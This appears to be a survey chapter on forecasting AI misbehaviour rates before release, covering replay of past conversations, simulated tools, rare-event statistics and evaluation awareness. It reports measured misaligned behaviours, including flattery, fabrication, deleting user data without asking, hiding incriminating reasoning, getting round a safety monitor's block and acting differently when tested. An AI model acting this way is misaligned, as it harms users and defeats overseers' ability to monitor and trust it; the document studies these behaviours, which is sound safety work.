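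The researchers later found two mistakes, both of which had favoured replay. An error in their code had made the forecasts from Challenging Prompts too weak. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the forecast of no change less accurate. Recalculating the score for that category shows that the wrong rate accounts for nearly all of the shift from 0.199 to 0.657. They published both corrections and write that the final 0.047 is not confirmatory, because they changed the analysis after seeing the results.

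The Challenging Prompts forecasts were also a weak baseline. To convert scores on difficult prompts into rates in real use, the researchers fitted a line on logarithmic scales for each category, using only three earlier models. Those models had failed 8% to 16% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, while GPT-5.4 failed none. Extending the line that far gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. This category accounted for more than a third of replay's total advantage, so that advantage partly reflects problems with the conversion as well as with the prompts.

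Williams and colleagues point out that replay beat the forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine. They sorted the categories by outcome, so the forecast of no change is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category in the first group and by less than that in every category in the second. The split shows that replay can pick up large changes, which is what a developer most needs before a release, but developers can't use it to decide beforehand which forecast to believe.

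### Separating the two sources of error

After release, testers can find out how much of a forecast's error came from the environment and how much from the contexts. They replay GPT-5.4 on its own traffic and compare three rates:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

The left side is the full forecast error. The first factor on the right is the environment error. Both of its rates are for the same model on contexts from the same traffic, so any difference beyond chance must come from the simulation, such as a web search that returns different results. The last factor is the context error, which compares GPT-5.4's simulated rates on old and new traffic with the environment held fixed.

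The errors from simulating the environment and from using the old model's traffic multiply, so they can cancel. Suppose a new model shows a behaviour 20 times per 100,000 responses in real use. The simulation halves the rate, so replaying the model on its own traffic gives only 10. Contexts from the old model's traffic provoke the behaviour 1.8 times as often, so the forecast is 18, which is within 10% of the true rate. If engineers fixed only the simulation, the forecast would rise to 36, which is 80% too high.

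For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from the product's, and they have since changed this.

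A developer cannot replay a new model on its own traffic before that traffic exists. It can replay the old model, though, and use it as a reference model in the same way as when correcting for session effects. If the simulation distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the corrected forecast is

$$\hat r(X) = r(Y) \times \frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(Y \to Y)}$$

For harassment, for example, GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0, but its simulated rate was only 37.6. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5, which the correction raises to 54.4, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. Across the nine categories for which the study gives all the figures, the correction would have lowered the geometric mean error from a factor of 1.48 to 1.39. However, this was calculated after the fact on a few categories, and the correction made the forecast worse for some of them.

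OpenAI compared simulated rates this way in its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model in July 2026. It had GPT-5.5 and a GPT-5.6 model called Sol respond to past conversations with GPT-5.5. Among categories of harmful content, OpenAI judged two differences significant. Sol's rate of disallowed sexual content was 40% higher than GPT-5.5's, at 0.07% of responses, and its rate of bad responses about mental health was about 40% lower, at 0.02%. Either difference could be a false alarm, because OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold for each category and didn't correct for the number of categories.

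The same system card reports that GPT-5.5's simulated rates differed from its real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. For several kinds of misaligned behaviour, the gap was too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI did not complete the last step of the procedure for GPT-5.5. It had changed its simulation software so much that it could no longer fairly compare the earlier forecasts with the real rates. Developers will keep having this problem, because each time they improve their measurements, the new results can't be fairly compared with older forecasts. One solution is to keep the old graders and software for a final run on the new model's traffic.

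### How recent the conversations should be

The study's forecasts for GPT-5.4 used conversations that were about six to 15 weeks old by the time of the real measurements. Many dated from the holiday season. Williams and colleagues chose long windows to cover more kinds of use and even out seasonal swings, but they doubted the choice after later analysis.

They compared how much the rate of each behaviour varied from week to week within one model's life with how much it changed from one model to the next. For the median category, the variation within a model's life was larger. The change of model mattered more only among the categories that varied most. If rates drift that much under a single model, contexts from the last few weeks should resemble upcoming ones better than contexts from months ago. The evidence is indirect because OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so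 some of the drift may have come from the product rather than its users.

A shorter window makes the estimated rate less precise only if it contains fewer conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 produces about 20 cases in 200,000 conversations, so the estimated rate has a standard error of about 22% of its value from chance alone. With 20,000 conversations, the expected number of cases falls to two and the standard error rises to about 71%. ChatGPT has enough users for OpenAI to draw all 200,000 conversations from a single week. A small company might have to go back months to collect that many, and would have to choose between using older conversations and having fewer cases.

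### Simulating the tools

Replay is harder when a model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read and change files, and the state of those files during the original conversation is usually gone. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, all of them tasks for which the complete code still existed. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the final turn, and a second copy of GPT-5.4 made up what each tool would have returned. They gave this simulator four aids:

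- the original conversation, so that a repeated call could get the same result, including any error
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that needed nothing from outside
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real, to test how realistic the simulations were. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

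Even if a judge can't tell two endings apart, misbehaviour may be more common in one than the other. The judge could miss a small difference in how often tools return errors, for example, and those errors may be what leads an agent to break a rule. The researchers had also rewritten the simulator's and judge's instructions over eight rounds, so the score may overstate how well the simulation works on other kinds of tasks. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks was a better check. OpenAI reports that the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour then agreed within the margins of error, but only barely.

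In July, Sol both did the tasks and acted as judge, and it took the simulated ending for real 42% of the time. A more capable judge could produce a lower figure even if the simulation had not deteriorated. OpenAI forecast that Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and saw an increase of similar size in its staff's real use. Some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based on the old model's traffic alone.

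OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to more than 54,000 Codex tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. OpenAI warns that this result describes risk inside the company and does not directly measure safety for outside users, who give the agent different work.

The comparison also depends on a grader that reads the models' reasoning. The same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so the grader may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour, which would make the fall look larger than it is. But Astra also does better in tests that count actions. After a safety monitor had blocked a command, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Tomek Korbak, one of the lead researchers on the replay study, told Transformer that he is "deeply worried" because models'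 reasoning reveals less than it used to.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators have no private traffic to replay, so Williams and colleagues tested whether the public WildChat dataset could replace it. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 WildChat conversations. The behaviour rates estimated from these answers differed from the real rates in ChatGPT by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to settle a single comparison.

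Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give more detail and add two older models. They found that 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For a behaviour with a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a forecast could be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Forecasts this accurate can separate common failures from very rare ones. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although the models in the original conversations did not show this behaviour.

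The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, such as promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for these behaviours were about 37 times those in the other categories. A few extreme errors probably account for most of that ratio, because the average error for all misaligned behaviour was a factor of 3.6. WildChat's short conversations contain little work of this kind, and 3% of those in the sample consisted only of a greeting.

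Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's doubts, roughly tripled.

An outside evaluator's results would probably be less accurate than even these. Sheahan and Carroll ran the WildChat conversations through the same safety and sampling systems as ChatGPT. The API lacks some of those systems, so an evaluator who uses it adds an environment error that nobody has measured. They also cannot apply the earlier correction, because the formula requires the old model's real rate.

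Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. For these models, the two rankings were almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may measure a general tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The accuracy of WildChat forecasts is known only for OpenAI's models, because no other developer has published comparable rates from its own traffic.

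### What one replayed turn leaves out

In a replayed conversation, the new model writes only the last response. The old model and a user reacting to it wrote everything before that. In real use, the new model's early answers affect what the user says next, and some faults compound from one turn to the next.

Suppose the old model flatters users in 1% of its responses. The new one does so in 5% of responses when its previous answer was sober, and in 50% when its previous answer was already flattering. Replay finds a flattering earlier answer in only 1% of contexts, so the forecast is

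$$0.99 \times 5\% + 0.01 \times 50\% = 5.5\%$$

In the new model's own long conversations, an answer has a 50% chance of being flattering if the previous answer was flattering, and a 5% chance otherwise. The rate $f$ of flattering answers therefore settles where $f = 0.05(1-f) + 0.5f$, which gives 9.1%. Replaying more old conversations would not reveal the difference, because they contain few of the contexts that the new model creates.

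Emotional reliance, in which a model encourages unhealthy dependence, is a likely candidate for this kind of error. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 32.1. The gap is consistent with this kind of error, but other errors could also have caused it.

Testers could continue the conversation with another model playing the user. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but they give no figures. A simulated user adds a new source of error, since it may give up sooner or complain more than a person would.

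OpenAI uses simulated users in a separate test of conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. On self-harm, the share of acceptable responses was 86.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for Sol. In the Challenging Prompts test, where the conversation before the graded response is fixed, the figures were 91.7% and 94.5%. Sol therefore scored slightly below GPT-5.5 only in the test with simulated users. The differences are small and the two tests use different cases, so this is only a hint that the format affects the results. Both tests use deliberately difficult material, and neither measures the rate in ordinary use.

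Replay also discards the user's reply to the original answer, which can be the clearest sign that something went wrong. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used reasoning models to find unknown faults from users' reactions. No user reacts to a replayed answer, so graders have to recognise faults without that evidence.

Old traffic also lacks the requests that people would make only to a more capable model. Williams and colleagues say that they tested successive GPT-5 models that were fairly alike, so their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capability. After release, testers can at least separate changes in traffic from the influence of the old model's answers by comparing forecast and real rates for opening messages alone. Those answers cannot have influenced opening messages, so any context error there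 comes from a change in who is asking or what they ask for.

### Outside scrutiny

OpenAI designed the method, chose the categories, supplied the graders and measured the outcomes. Its researchers also reported a main test that failed and corrected errors that had favoured them, which makes their account more credible. But other people have mostly commented on the method rather than replicated it. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the shift from difficult prompts to typical traffic.

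The Decoder reported in its key points that the simulation had predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, but omitted that this figure covers only large changes. Without that restriction, the figure for the same nine categories is 74%. A forum post announcing the study attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study, although only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4.

A full replication would need another developer to try the method on its own traffic, or an independent group to run the frozen graders inside OpenAI. Outsiders can check the registered forecasts and their dates, but not the observed rates.

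## Estimating behaviour too rare or too new to appear in the sample

Replayed conversations, like any other test, show only the failures that occur in them. A behaviour may be missing because it is rare, because the test left out the situations that provoke it, or because those situations do not exist yet. A larger sample can reveal rare behaviour but not behaviour in situations the test left out, for which testers need new data or an explicit assumption. Testers cannot yet sample situations that will arise only once people have a new model or tool.

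### Tests without failures

If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent prompts, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have a probability of only 5%. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, so

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a model has no failures in 300 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. A product that gives a million answers a day could therefore pass such a test and still fail 10,000 times a day.

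A clean result also does little to separate two low failure rates. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, calculated this for a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing every prompt, and one that fails 0.05% of the time has a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} = 0.77$$

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should afterwards give the higher one a probability of 44% instead of 50%.

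Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the most that any single result could shift the odds between two such hypotheses within a given testing budget. The table shows how many clean prompts it takes to reduce the odds of the higher rate.

| Rates compared | Odds halved | Odds cut to a tenth | Odds cut to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
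| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

A clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot even halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such rare harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

Kaur also argues that for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true for 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, but it is easy to misread. The expected number of failures is 5.2 at 1% and 2.6 at 0.5%, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than no failures.

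These calculations assume independent trials. Similar prompts tend to pass or fail together, which makes a clean result more likely at any given failure rate. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, and the upper limit would rise from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. Kaur considers this adjustment rough and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate.

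### Jeffreys smoothing

Sometimes testers need a single estimate rather than an upper limit. After a clean test, the observed rate is zero, which causes trouble in further calculations. Nobody can divide by it or take its logarithm, and a forecast of exactly zero gets an infinitely bad score if one failure occurs. Jeffreys smoothing avoids this by adding half a failure and half a pass to the counts. For $K$ failures in $N$ answers, the estimate is

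$$\frac{K + \tfrac12}{N+1}$$

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses this smoothing formula for its forecasts and baselines. For example, no earlier model had failed any of the extremism prompts in OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test, so the unsmoothed failure rates were all zero. Zero has no logarithm, so without smoothing the researchers could not have fitted a line to the logarithms of those rates.

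With no failures in 200,000 answers, the smoothed rate is 0.25 per 100,000, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 per 100,000. The smoothed rate is a compromise value and a poor guide to how high the true rate could be. It also depends on the number of answers, so a model with no failures gets a smoothed rate of 0.5% after 100 answers and 0.005% after 10,000.

### OpenAI's detection threshold

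Counting works only for behaviours that testers already know to look for. Williams and colleagues also wanted to know how common an unknown kind of misbehaviour could be in GPT-5.4's real traffic without their automated audit finding it. They assumed that the audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total risk of missing one at 5%, they allowed a risk of 0.5% for each. The threshold $\theta$ is the lowest rate that satisfies

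$$P\big(\text{fewer than 10 cases in } N \text{ answers}\big) \le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

With about 700,000 conversations, $\theta$ is 0.00286%. At that rate the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and the probability of fewer than ten is 0.5%. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, so if the assumptions hold, any that existed was rarer than about 3 in 100,000. At a million answers a day, that still allows up to 28 cases a day.

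The threshold applies to a sample of real traffic after release. The same rule would give a threshold of 0.01% for the 200,000 conversations that OpenAI replayed before release.

The weakest assumption is that the audit never misses a kind of misbehaviour with ten or more cases. If it needed 40 cases to detect a pattern, the threshold would rise to 0.0083%, and if it could not detect the behaviour at all, there would be no threshold. The researchers' evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, before GPT-5.1's release. They describe this evidence as limited.

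### Sampling risky contexts more often

Testers can find more failures with the same number of prompts by oversampling risky contexts, and can then reweight the results to correct for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future versions of their method.

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 of 100,000 answers, and a classifier identifies the riskiest 1% of contexts, which produce 90% of the cases. A random sample of 200,000 contexts would contain about two cases, so the standard error would be 71% of the rate. If testers instead sampled 100,000 contexts from the risky group and 100,000 from the rest, they would find about 90 cases in the risky group. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all contexts would then give an overall estimate with a standard error of 33% of the rate.

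Nearly all the remaining error comes from the contexts that the classifier labelled safe. About one test in ten finds a failure there, and that single failure roughly doubles the overall estimate. If a test finds none, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 for those contexts, which is three times the true overall rate. Oversampling therefore measures failures well in the contexts that the classifier flagged, but it cannot rule out failures in the contexts that the classifier missed.

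### Rare answers to one prompt

A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if someone asks again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. For each request, they collected each model's most likely answer and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

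| Model | Most likely answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers sampled per request can change which model looks safer. When few were sampled, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5, but after about 1,000 answers per request, it had given them to more requests.

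Some of the increase may come from the grader. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never complied would still get at least one flag on 63% of the requests. Olmo's figure is low, so false alarms were probably rarer than this, at least on Olmo's answers. When a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 answers, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce ten false flags for each real case, so people have to check the flagged answers.

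Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by sampling from an altered, less safe version of the model:

1. They compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and find the direction in which the two differ.
2. They push the activations in that direction while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more common.
3. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the altered version would.
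4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of samples.

If the altered version writes a failing answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. These ratios become extreme in long answers, which is also a problem when testers reuse an old model's answers. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the two versions' probabilities and by having the original model write everything after the first few tokens.

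With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling with the same number would find no harmful answer 95% of the time. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it does not cover the smallest estimates, which can be as low as a few in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it can miss a kind of harmful answer that the altered version rarely writes.

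Even an accurate probability applies only to one wording of a question. For Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was 5 in a trillion. The worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 0.15%. A typical rewording would change the estimate less, but a test with one wording per question could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

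### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A product receives far more prompts than any test contains, and the worst of them will probably be more dangerous than the worst in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to forecast the difference. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose models they tested.

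They start by estimating the elicitation probability $p$ of every test prompt, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour. They convert it to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and take the ten highest scores. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, the theory predicts that far enough into the tail, for many distributions,

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit this line to the ten scores and extend it to the score that only one prompt in $n$ would exceed, $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$. Converting that score back to a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of $n$ prompts.

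The straight line means that $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor, 0.8 in this invented example, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Riskiest prompt in | $-\ln p$ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 7.4 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.9 | 0.28% |

Small errors grow as the line gets longer. If the second measured probability had been 0.02% instead of 0.01%, the last forecast would have been 0.95%, more than three times as high.

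Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling answers.

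The extreme value method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates before a release, and the simpler method underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

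In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword specific to each substance. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, probably partly because the measured probabilities could not be extremely small with only 100 to 500 answers per prompt, which left less room for large errors. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether any prompt would have a more than 50% chance of producing the keyword.

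Many low-risk prompts can together make a failure likely, so the riskiest prompt is not always the main concern. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of only 0.001%, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they used 1,000 test prompts.

The forecasts depend on the ten highest scores, so they vary with which prompts happen to be sampled. They also assume that the test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution. The experiments guaranteed this by drawing both from the same pool, but people who attack a model change their methods when they see what works.

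Angell and colleagues apply the same theory to their own estimates and report reliable forecasts for unseen requests. They wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and divided all the rewordings at random between a test set and a deployment set, so almost every request appeared in both sets in different words. Their result is stronger evidence that the forecasts work for new wordings of familiar requests than for new requests.

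### Rare inputs that no sample contains

Both of those methods start from prompts that testers already have. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses the harder case of a model that always gives the same answer to the same input and misbehaves only on inputs too rare to turn up in a sample. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, studied three very small models with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight defined distributions and estimated how often each model would choose a particular next token. They used more than four billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method they tested had a budget of about 65,000 model runs.

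"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two importance sampling methods, which look for inputs that make the target token more likely, then reweight the results to match the original input distribution. The first method changes the probability of each input token separately. The second changes an input step by step, so it can also find tokens that matter in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

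Activation extrapolation needs no example of the rare event. Wu and Hilton's main version records the model's final internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 samples into about four billion artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many of these would produce the target token. The method relies on the two parts being independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

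Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, and both approaches did better than naive sampling. But importance sampling fails when the inputs that cause the behaviour are too hard to find. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, for example, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but you could easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

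The errors Wu and Hilton reported understate those a tester would get in practice. Their error measure could not handle zeros, which many of the estimates were, so they adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. A tester who needs these methods would not have that information. Parulekar and Liu replaced the error measure with one that accepts zeros in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate their probabilities.

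Parulekar and Liu's own method moves towards the rare event in stages. It keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, generates similar ones, and repeats. If 10% pass each of three stages and 20% of the last group produce the token, the estimated probability is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.0002$$

When the measure penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did better than activation extrapolation on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. When the measure penalised underestimates much more, activation extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. All these tests covered a single output token, whereas most harmful behaviour takes a whole answer or a series of actions.

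*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same staged approach to whole answers, without access to the model's internals. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce extremely long answers. But their prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers with the help of another model, and the estimates varied substantially depending on which model they used for this. The researchers warn that the probabilities are reference values for comparing models under the same artificial prompts, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

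### Uses that the test left out

None of these methods can estimate behaviour in a kind of use missing from the test. OpenAI's replays, for example, left out every conversation with an attached file. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking the test to real use, even finding no failures in the test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use, because all the failures could occur in contexts the test never samples.

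If testers know how much of real use their test covers, they can calculate bounds. Let $c$ be the share of use that the test covers, $r$ the failure rate there, and $u$ the unknown rate in the rest. The overall rate is

$$R = c\,r + (1-c)\,u$$

Suppose a test covers 90% of use and finds a failure rate of 2%. The covered part contributes 0.9 × 2% = 1.8 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The untested 10% contributes nothing if the model never fails there and 10 points if it always does, so the overall rate lies between 1.8% and 11.8%. More prompts of the same kind cannot narrow this range, because its width equals the untested share.

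The worst case is usually far too pessimistic, so testers can assume a limit on how much worse the untested uses are. If their failure rate is at most $k$ times the tested one, then

$$R \le r\,\big(c + k(1-c)\big)$$

| Untested uses are at most | Upper limit for the overall rate |
|---|---|
| As bad as tested uses | 2.0% |
| 3 times as bad | 2.4% |
| 10 times as bad | 3.8% |
| 50 times as bad (failure every time) | 11.8% |

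These limits leave out chance error. If the 2% came from 20 failures in 1,000 prompts, its 95% interval would be 1.3% to 3.1%. The worst-case range would then widen to 1.2% to 12.8%, and the limit for $k=3$ would rise to 3.7%.

When comparing two models, testers can calculate how large a difference in the untested uses would reverse the result. Suppose the tests cover 90% of use, and in that part model A fails 2% of the time and model B fails 1%. This gives B an overall advantage of 0.9 percentage points. B would lose that advantage only if its failure rate in the untested 10% were at least 9 points higher than A's. A gap that large would be surprising if the untested uses were a different style of homework question, but not if they involved a tool that B handles badly.

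A small random sample from the untested uses is the best evidence for a limit. In the example, if 60 independent prompts from those uses produced no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate there would be about 5%, and the upper limit for overall use would fall from 11.8% to 2.3%. Adding these 60 prompts is much more useful than adding thousands to the part already tested.

If testers cannot get such a sample, an older model's results may help. A developer that tested an older model both with and without attached files could check how much the failure rate rose with files. Testers can also compare the failure rate of each tested kind of use with that of the others. If none fails more than twice as often as the others, a limit of three is easier to defend. This evidence is weaker when testers skipped a use because it was hard to test, since the same difficulty may also make failures more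 common. In that case, they should report the result for several values of $k$ instead of choosing one.

### Uses that do not exist yet

Past traffic can't supply a value of $k$ for a new ability. Suppose a new model can make payments from a user's account, which no earlier model could do. Replaying old conversations would produce no mistaken payments, but only because they contain no payments. In the rule of three, $n$ is zero, so any failure rate from 0 to 100% remains possible. An older model's results with attached files or web searches don't help either, because we have no evidence that payments would go wrong at a similar rate.

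Nobody knows in advance what share of use will involve payments, or how many people will try to misuse them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even oversampling and reweighting old conversations would not be enough if those conversations do not trigger the new risk.

Developers can test payments in a simulated environment before release. Such tests can show whether particular mistakes are possible and how often they occur in the invented tasks, but not how often users will give the model similar tasks. A limited release provides the first sample of real payments. If 3,000 independent payments go through without a mistake, the upper limit on the mistake rate is 0.1%, or 1,000 mistakes in a million payments. This limit applies only to payments like those of the first users, who may be more careful or more technical than later ones. If 50 people made all 3,000 payments, the effective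 sample size could be much smaller.

Jones and colleagues suggest updating extreme value forecasts as real requests arrive. A developer would track the highest elicitation probabilities seen so far and estimate how much longer the product could run before a failure became likely. In the meantime, the developer can cap the size of each payment or require the user to confirm it, which limits the damage from a mistake while its probability is unknown.

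## Allowing for models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test can give the wrong failure rate even when it covers every kind of use in the right proportions. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability or tendency to recognise tests.

Reweighting cannot correct for this, because it changes how much each stratum counts and the error lies in the failure rates within the strata. If $W_k$ is the share of stratum $k$ in real use, the error that remains after reweighting is

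$$\sum_k W_k\,\big(r_k^{\text{test}} - r_k^{\text{use}}\big)$$

Suppose a model fails on 4% of homework questions in both tests and real use, but on medical questions it fails 8% of the time in tests and 12% in real use. If real use is 80% homework and 20% medicine, the true failure rate is 5.6%, but a test with the same mix gives 4.8%. Doubling the weight of medicine to 40% would bring the test result to 5.6%, but a tester would have to know the true rate already to choose that weight.

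Dividing each stratum into prompts that look like tests and prompts that look real would help only if the test contained both. If every test prompt looks like a test, the group that looks real contains no test prompts, so the overlap condition fails.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

To measure recognition, researchers usually show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found values from 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 models. It reports that *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found values up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

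A model may recognise a test without ever mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a difference between test prompts and real ones in the internal activations of six open models. At the best layer of each model, the activations separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7. But on a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. Models were also not reliably more likely to mention a test when a prompt looked more test-like internally (rank correlation below 0.19). The real prompts came from WildChat and the test prompts from a benchmark, so some of the internal difference may reflect subject or format.

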